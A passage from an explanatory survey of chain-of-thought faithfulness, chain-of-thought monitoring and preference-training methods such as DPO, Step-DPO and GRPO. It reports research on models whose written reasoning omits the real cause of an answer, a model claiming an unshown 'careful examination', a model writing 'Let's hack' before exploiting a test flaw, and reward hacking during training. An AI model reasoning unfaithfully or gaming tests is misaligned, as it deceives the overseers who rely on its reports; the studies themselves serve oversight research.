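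The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The columns on changed answers show averages over the places where the researchers cut the chain or added the mistake.

| Questions | Answer changed, chain cut | Answer changed, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
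| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its chain for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without one. Greater reliance on the chain didn't necessarily mean a larger gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often affected the answer but improved accuracy by only one point. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the 175-billion-weight model.

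If changing the chain doesn't change the answer, the model had probably already reached the answer before writing the chain. Lanham and colleagues point out that such a chain can still be faithful, since a model may accurately describe reasons it didn't need to write down. They also found that having a model paraphrase the chains barely affected accuracy, which suggests that no useful information was hidden in the exact wording.

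Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in tests of this kind. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a small model may simply copy that line. When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. With the answer line removed beforehand, the same corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately:

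| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct steps** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong steps** | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affected accuracy far more than the steps did. A test that corrupts the end of a solution could therefore wrongly suggest that the model does its important reasoning there. The answer line's effect fades in larger models. Qwen 2.5 32B followed a wrong answer line after correct steps only 1% of the time.

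This criticism applies more to Lanham and colleagues' cutting test, because their model almost always stated its answer near the end of the chain. It applies less to the test with mistakes, in which the model itself wrote the later steps and the answer.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

Unfaithful chains also occur with ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer had to be yes. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It usually also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but this time its stated reason was that "south of" means little for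 places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

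Some of these contradictions may come from memory instead of a hidden preference for yes or no, because changing the order of the names could change which facts the model recalls. Differences in recall can't explain every case, though. In about 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument without being inconsistent about the facts.

The researchers found another kind of unfaithfulness in solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had shown no such examination, and gave the right answer, n = 1. Readers might mistake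 this for a proof. Models with thinking on took such shortcuts less often.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for more cases by changing parts of a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It found chains of thought that gave the wrong reason for a choice, and others that left out important parts of the decision.

### Which steps matter

A chain may contain hundreds of steps, and readers naturally assume that the important-looking ones matter most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgments with each step's measured effect. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original response. The effect of step t, which they call its advantage, is

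$$A_t=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{steps up to }t)-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{steps before }t)$$

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, although the two sentences look equally important on the page.

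Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, after allowing for the noise in their samples. Such steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of the steps in one set of math solutions by Qwen3 1.7B with thinking off.

Consequential steps were even rarer when the prompt contained a cue. The researchers gave the same model, with thinking on, 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The share of responses that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A chain can therefore mention the cue, and pass the hint test, even though none of its steps changed the likely outcome.

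The final answer can depend on a step that has no advantage. If the model would almost always make the same calculation from that point, writing it doesn't change the probability of the answer. The starting probability is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it includes all the reasoning the model has yet to write. With thinking on, the share of math responses that were likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began, but the high starting probability may only show that the model reasons reliably.

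The researchers then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading the chain. Without special training, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Training helped, mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained models rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, compared with 8–16% in responses that ended in a right answer. Errors may be easier to spot than the step that leads to a solution. The steps that lead to wrong answers also often state the final answer, which makes them easy to guess.

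### When the model needs the chain

Most hint tests use clues that a model can understand without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR used math problems that the models consistently failed and required whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin, so the model had to count 54 characters to get 4,056.

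Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the important steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the usual hint test, because a chain that does the clue's calculation passes even if the model says the numbers came from a dream. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues.

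METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the prompts and decide whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If one run in 100 used a clue, only about a fifth of the flags would be right, so someone would still have to check them. The runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, and its failed attempts may have made clue use easier to detect.

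The models often ignored the clues unless METR used a special prompt, so the results may not carry over to more natural conditions. The results still fit Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely most on the chain of thought when they do badly without it. A chain of thought is more informative about a long calculation than about a simple preference.

### The case for keeping chains legible

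*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes, argues that reading chains of thought can help people notice harmful plans before a model acts on them. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. For tasks with enough serial steps, a transformer has to use the chain as working memory, and people can currently understand most of what it writes there. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but this habit is a less dependable safeguard.

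Korbak and colleagues warn that the chains could stop being legible. Training that rewards only right answers could let chains drift from ordinary language, and training that rewards good-looking chains could make them less faithful. New kinds of model might reason in internal numbers without writing any text. The researchers recommend that developers measure how well people or other models can monitor the chains, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitoring becomes harder during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model.

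*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility and coverage. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the chain. A legible chain can have poor coverage, for example when a model argues clearly but leaves out the hint that decided its answer. The paper advises against training on these scores, because a model might learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

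Korbak and colleagues don't claim that a harmless-looking chain proves a model is safe. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and a more capable model can reason more without writing anything down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models are getting better at reasoning without written steps, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring chains. It also found that training for monitorability can make chains more informative, but it is not yet clear whether the gains last through further training.

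## Training a model's reasoning with preference pairs

When a model attempts the same problem several times, it writes different chains of thought, and often only some of them reach the right answer. If the answer is known, a program can make preference pairs from these attempts without human judgment, by marking a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. DPO then trains the model to favour reasoning that leads to right answers.

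### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, repeated this process in rounds. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model solved every problem 30 times, writing its reasoning before the answer.
2. A program compared the final answers with the answer key and sorted the solutions into right and wrong.
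3. The researchers made ten pairs for each problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. They trained the model on these pairs, using a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model. The trained model began the next round.

If the model never solved a problem, Pang and colleagues used the human-written solution from the dataset as the chosen one. If it always solved a problem, they skipped that problem because they had no wrong solution. A model that is right 99% of the time on a problem has a 74% chance of getting all 30 attempts right, so easy problems drop out as the model improves. For the last two rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 to try to get more wrong solutions.

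The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{n_w}$$

Here m is the DPO margin, $n_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, and α, which they set to 1, is the strength of the added term. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test problems when the model gives one answer per problem.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
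| SFT on the chosen solutions from round 1 | 65.2% |
| Ordinary DPO on the pairs from round 1 | 61.8% |
| Round 1 of the full method | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Each round added less than the one before, probably in part because the problems stayed the same. New samples still helped more than extra pairs from the old model, since doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. The final model was more accurate with one answer per problem than the original model was with a vote over 32 answers (70.7%). Voting raised the final model's accuracy to 88.7%.

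### Why ordinary DPO fell short

With the same pairs, ordinary DPO did worse than SFT. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Starting from a model already trained with SFT on those solutions didn't help, and accuracy was 60.3%. With the likelihood term, the log-probability of the chosen solutions rose.

SFT has a different weakness. When Pang and colleagues trained a model only on correct solutions, incorrect ones also became more likely, and nearly as likely as the correct ones. Correct and incorrect solutions probably share much of their wording, so a model needs to see the rejected solutions to learn how they differ.

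The likelihood term also mattered on the harder MATH problems. Ordinary DPO left accuracy almost unchanged (12.5% before, 12.4% after), while three rounds of the full method raised it to 20.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 77.8% to 82.8%, and three rounds of the full method raised it to 86.7%.

A guess is right about a quarter of the time on such questions, so some of the chosen solutions must have contained bad reasoning. The method worked anyway, but it doesn't check the steps, so it would count a chain like LaMDA's muddled one about the penguins as a good example. It also needs questions with a definite answer. Pang and colleagues tested it on only one starting model, and they leave open whether the likelihood term is necessary when the solutions come from other models.

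### Correcting the first wrong step

A wrong solution often starts well and goes wrong halfway. If the training data mark the whole solution as rejected, DPO can also lower the probability of its correct steps. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, therefore compare single steps. They build their pairs in three stages:

1. **Collect errors.** The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
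2. **Find the first wrong step.** GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order. The first wrong one becomes the rejected step.
3. **Get a correct step.** The model continues several times from the last correct step. The researchers keep a continuation that reaches the right answer, and its first step becomes the chosen step.

In one problem, the model had to find the smallest positive x for which x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. It correctly reduced this to finding the remainder of −2505. In the rejected step, it added 12 × 210 and got 30 instead of 15, which led to a final answer of 6. In the chosen step, it divided −2505 by 12, got a remainder of −9, and added 12 to reach the right answer, 3.

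The loss is DPO's, but the correct steps before the error, $s_{<k}$, become part of the prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\Big)$$

The table shows accuracy on MATH for two models that Lai and colleagues had first fine-tuned on 299,000 worked solutions.

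| Model | SFT only | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

Step-DPO beat DPO with both models, but the gain for the smaller one is hardly convincing because each score, based on 5,000 test problems, has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The evidence is better for large models, since Llama 3 70B also gained 2.6 points. Step-DPO also helped a version of Qwen2 72B that its developer had already trained with human feedback, raising its score from 69.4 to 70.8.

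Training takes fewer than 500 steps for the largest models, and most of the effort goes into finding the errors. GPT-4 could also have written the corrected steps, but when Lai and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, it scored 55.1, compared with 55.8 when it was trained on its own corrections. They attribute the lower score to GPT-4's steps being unlikely under the model in training, which makes them harder to learn. The difference is again small, though it agrees with other evidence in favour of on-policy data.

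In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that this method ignores every step except the first wrong one and depends on people or GPT-4 to find that step. They instead train a separate model to score all the steps.

### Pairs from a tree search

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, turn the steps that a tree-of-thoughts search drops into training data. (The CPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison is a different method with the same initials.)

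At each point in the search, the model generates ten possible next steps and evaluates whether each is likely to help. The search keeps the best five and continues until it reaches an answer. Each step on the selected path becomes a chosen step, and the alternatives at the same point become rejected steps. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. After training, the model writes an ordinary chain of thought without searching.

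Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of general questions, fact-checking and arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy, with the average time per question on one graphics processor in brackets.

| Model | Tree search for every question | SFT on the selected paths | Chain of Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.1% (1,749 s) | 38.3% (37 s) | 40.9% (38 s) |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8% (2,187 s) | 43.1% (55 s) | 45.2% (56 s) |
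| Mistral 7B | 47.8% (4,229 s) | 45.8% (46 s) | 49.1% (48 s) |

The trained models were about as accurate as the search and answered 57.5 times faster on average. They were also an average of 4.3 points more accurate than the untrained models with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

The search still has to run once for each training question. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that combine two facts, Llama 2 7B needed data from about 120 questions before training helped. Training on data from fewer than 80 made the model worse. A search took about 1,170 seconds per question on this dataset, so 120 questions would take about 39 hours. A developer would recover that time after answering a little over 120 new questions without the search.

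Zhang and colleagues also tried training on pairs of complete paths, which did worse than SFT. They attribute this to the opening that two paths from the same tree often share, which made up 28% of the length on Bamboogle. Suppose both paths begin "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 =", and one ends in 11 and the other in 15. The log-probability of the opening appears in the DPO loss twice with opposite signs, so it cancels, and the model learns only from the last number. With a pair at every step, the model can also learn from comparisons of the opening steps.

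This can be true even if, as Lai and colleagues worry, DPO penalizes correct early steps. Steps cancel only when their wording is identical, so DPO can make a correct step less likely when the two answers word it differently. Step-DPO avoids that penalty by training only on the step where the error occurs. Chain of Preference Optimization also trains the model to prefer one correct opening over another.

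Its labels are less reliable, however, because they aren't checked against an answer key. The model evaluates its own steps, so if the search selects a wrong path, the resulting pairs train the model to prefer wrong reasoning.

### When the data contain only answers

All these methods start from data with written reasoning. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens without it. The task is to translate a question about a database into SQL, the language used to retrieve the answer. The main dataset, Bird, has 9,428 training questions, each with a correct query but no explanation of how to reach it.

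The researchers fine-tuned ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights on the queries, then sampled new queries from each model. They ran these on the database to see which gave the right result, and paired right queries with wrong ones for DPO. Accuracy fell for six of the ten models. Changing the settings, adding an SFT term and replacing DPO with KTO each raised accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

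Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions for the training questions. It saw the correct query, so it only had to explain it. They repeated the training with these solutions, and now DPO improved all ten models. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Queries only: SFT | … then DPO | With reasoning: SFT | … then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
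| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| CodeS 7B | 56.8 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |

SFT on written reasoning lowered the scores of several models, so part of DPO's gain made up for that loss. Llama gained 4.4 points from DPO but ended up only 2.2 points above its score after SFT on queries alone.

Liu and colleagues' main explanation is that written reasoning reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing better work. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B's implicit reward for its own queries kept rising after their accuracy had started to fall, and the share of queries that wouldn't run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. With reasoning, that share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. The model also became better at telling right responses from wrong ones and, unlike the version without reasoning, kept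 improving as the researchers added preference pairs.

The kinds of errors that DPO corrected fit this account. Some questions need data from two tables that are linked only through a third. DPO fixed 32% of the errors in combining tables when the model wrote out its reasoning, and 16% when it didn't. Having explanations seems to matter more than their quality, since DPO also worked with solutions from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion weights.

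Likelihood displacement may also be part of the problem, because right and wrong queries can differ by only a few tokens. But an SFT term usually counters displacement and helped little here, so displacement is probably not the whole explanation.

### Rewarding fresh samples

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of answer check but doesn't need pairs. The reward for a response is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximizes the average reward, often with a KL penalty as in RLHF.

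Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for this. It resembles PPO but replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of response i:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

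R stands for the rewards in the group, and std for their standard deviation. The update then works as in PPO. For a group of eight responses, the advantages are:

| Right responses | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward a rare correct response or away from a rare mistake. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Similarly, Pang and colleagues could not make pairs from problems their model always solved.

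The larger change is that GRPO regularly samples new responses, so it can correct mistakes that appear during training. DPO with stored pairs keeps training on solutions that the model may no longer write. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization falls in between, sampling new responses once per round. Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and DPO in mathematics when DPO also used fairly recent samples, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less than how recent the samples are. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

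Generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute when chains of thought are long. Responses from Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. The developers used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to update the weights, and the eight still spent three quarters of their time waiting for responses.

RLVR also needs a way to check answers. When no answer key exists, some researchers use a majority vote among the model's own responses. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for online DPO, with responses that match the majority as chosen and the others as rejected. As with self-consistency, more samples can't correct a model that is usually wrong. For questions with two possible answers, the paper's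 bound implies that if a model is right 30% of the time, the majority of 31 samples will be wrong more than 91% of the time. In those cases, DPO trains the model towards the wrong answer.

### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

Developers can train a model on stored pairs and then use reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on up to 200,000 pairs, then RLVR. Following the delta learning recipe, each pair had a chain of thought from Qwen3 32B as the preferred response and one from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected response. The reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, programming, following precise instructions and chat, and a model judged the chat responses.

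The table shows the 32B model's scores after each stage. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR, first release | RLVR, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
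| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

In the first release, DPO improved mathematics and programming more than RLVR did. DPO also made the model worse at following precise instructions, but RLVR more than reversed that loss. Their relative contributions depend on how long each stage runs, since the extended training added another 5.6 points on AIME and lowered the AlpacaEval score to its level before DPO.

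DPO helped even though more imitation would have hurt. The developers tested this on a 7B version by training it further on the chosen responses alone, and separately with DPO on the full pairs:

| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| … then more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
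| … then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

The extra SFT lowered the score on every test. The developers suspect the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on these tests, so a better model's chains of thought aren't necessarily good to imitate.

They also tested whether DPO was still worth doing before reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B model, starting either directly after SFT or after DPO.

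| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Applying RLVR after DPO gave the best average score, although it slightly lowered the LiveCodeBench score. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so a difference of about a point on one test means little.

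DPO may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT because it increases the number of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes writes one. On AIME problems, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to get at least one of several attempts right, even though its token choices were less varied.

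## The research trends of 2024 that the two methods represent

In 2024, many developers of open models trained on preferences with simpler methods than full RLHF, most often DPO. Researchers also found that year that models could solve much harder problems if they did more computation before answering, which a chain-of-thought prompt makes them do on a small scale. By December 2026, DPO was one of several training stages for many open models, and the strongest chatbots reasoned at length by default.

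### How developers took up DPO

Zephyr-β showed how little hardware preference training could need. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and used only responses and judgments that other models had produced. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, an RLHF-trained model with ten times as many weights, scored 6.86. But the larger model was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, and Zephyr was much worse than commercial models at mathematics and programming.

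Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, brought DPO to a larger model. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes training the chat version with SFT and then DPO. The chat version led the open models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its rating of 1121 was 44 points above that of Llama 2 Chat 70B, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons between the two. The commercial Claude 2.1 had a similar rating of 1117. The paper gives no scores for a version without DPO, so it isn't clear how much DPO contributed.

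Meta had the resources for large-scale reinforcement learning but chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO took less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval.

Meta repeated SFT and DPO over six rounds, collecting new human comparisons each time, instead of making one pass through a fixed set of pairs. It also trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt as SFT examples. DPO mainly used the latest comparisons, whose responses came from the best models of the previous rounds, so the pairs stayed fairly close to what the model being trained would write.

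The team also added a likelihood term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, much as Pang and colleagues had done. It excluded from the loss the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message, because models trained with those tokens included sometimes repeated the end of a response or stopped abruptly. The team suspected that this happened because the same tokens appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the loss pushed their likelihood both up and down.

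Chinese developers also combined DPO with a reward model. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training first on stored pairs, then on new responses from the current policy, with a reward model picking the best and worst. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes the same two stages, with 16 responses to each prompt and two rounds of new samples. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used DPO on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where it could check the responses. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a dataset of about 150,000 pairs, each with one response that passed the checks and one that failed.

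*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compared PPO with DPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's average score was slightly lower, although the developers had not fully tuned it and thought more work could raise it. They used DPO for most of their preference experiments and kept PPO for RLVR. For the 8B model, that later RLVR stage took 65 hours on eight GPUs and raised the average score only from 64.4 to 64.8, but the GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6.

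In December 2024, OpenAI added preference fine-tuning based on DPO to its paid service for customizing GPT-4o. Customers could upload preference pairs and have OpenAI run the training, so they no longer needed their own training hardware.

### DPO in the models of 2026

DPO is still a standard part of training open models. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical methods for training a model after pretraining. Five technical reports from 2026 show how developers now combine them: *Ministral 3* from Mistral AI, *EngGPT2*, the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, *Thomson*, and *Apertus 1.5*, by Xu, Turki and colleagues, on a family of Swiss university models.

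| Model | Place of DPO in training | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, reasoning version | Last, after reinforcement learning | The model's new responses, scored by a reward model |
| EngGPT2 | After SFT | Compared responses, with no separate reward model |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | An extra alignment step | The model's new responses, scored by a reward model |
| Thomson | Two stages before reinforcement learning | A broad collection, then synthetic pairs for research tasks |
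| Apertus 1.5 8B | After RLVR | New responses |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | After RLVR | Stored pairs and new responses |

Thomson's developers put DPO first because it needs much less compute than reinforcement learning, which has to find the right behaviour by sampling. Preference pairs can teach a model which name to use and how to format its output. Mistral AI uses DPO at the end of training to improve conversation and instruction-following. It removes the chain of thought from each response before the reward model scores it, so the score depends only on what the user would see.

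Phoenix-VL's developers wanted to stop the model from producing responses that never end, and after online DPO the rate was down to 3.8%. They also changed how the loss uses the reward model. Instead of treating the higher-scoring response as the certain winner, they weight both possible orders by the reward model's probability p that the first response is better. With m for the DPO margin, the loss for a pair is then

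$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when σ(m) equals p. If the reward model's probability p is 0.55, the best margin m is 0.2, and if p is 0.95, the best margin is 2.9. The change therefore reduces the overfitting that Azar and colleagues described, as long as the reward model's probabilities are reasonable.

Developers who generate new responses during training have given up some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive in 2023. Others still choose DPO mainly to avoid that work. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that searches for information over many steps. Online reinforcement learning is especially expensive for this kind of model. Its developers had a model judge several attempts at each task, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 pairs. The developers of LFM2, a family of small models, trained on about 700,000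 conversations using variants of DPO that adjust for length. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains the choice as a trade-off between capability and the speed of trying new versions.

The training itself is affordable for a small group. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 preference pairs to train all the weights of a 7B Olmo 3 model, and each run took about 40 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* assumes, a run would cost about $80. That excludes the cost of making the pairs, finding good settings through other runs, and producing the starting model. The Allen Institute spent about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs to produce the first Olmo 3 Think 32B, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, and 47 of those days went on pretraining and related stages. DPO made it cheap to improve an existing model, but small groups still depend on others to release one.

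### Developers who dropped DPO or don't say

DeepSeek used DPO for its first chat models in January 2024 but has since moved to other methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights and names no DPO stage. Its developers first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, using SFT and then GRPO. They then combined more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. With $\pi_i$ for specialist i and $w_i$ for its weight, the loss is

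$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

The KL divergence here is the same quantity as in RLHF's penalty, but it pulls the model towards its teachers instead of holding it near its starting point. It also provides a more detailed training signal than GRPO, which usually gives a whole response one reward, because this loss compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary at every token.

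DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, the model itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. This approach still uses people's preferences, but it gets them from the criteria and a small set of human annotations instead of a large collection of preference pairs.

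Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models were trained with DPO. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning. It doesn't name the algorithm, describe the training data or mention any preference-training stage. OpenAI's DPO service for customers shows that the company considered the method useful, but not that it trained its own models this way.

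Developers who release their weights often withhold details too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 82% of Meta's human comparisons were about general English, but doesn't give the total. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of what developers disclose, found no figure for how much human preference data Qwen used, no information about filtering and no public dataset. The technical reports therefore show that DPO remains common among open models, but not how common it is among the most capable ones.

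### More computation at answer time

Two papers from the summer of 2024 measured how much a model could gain from extra computation without further training. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model attempt real software problems many times. It solved 15.9% of the problems when given one attempt and 56% when given 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Tests could identify the working solutions, but on tasks without such a check, using voting or reward models to choose an answer stopped yielding more correct answers after a few hundred samples.

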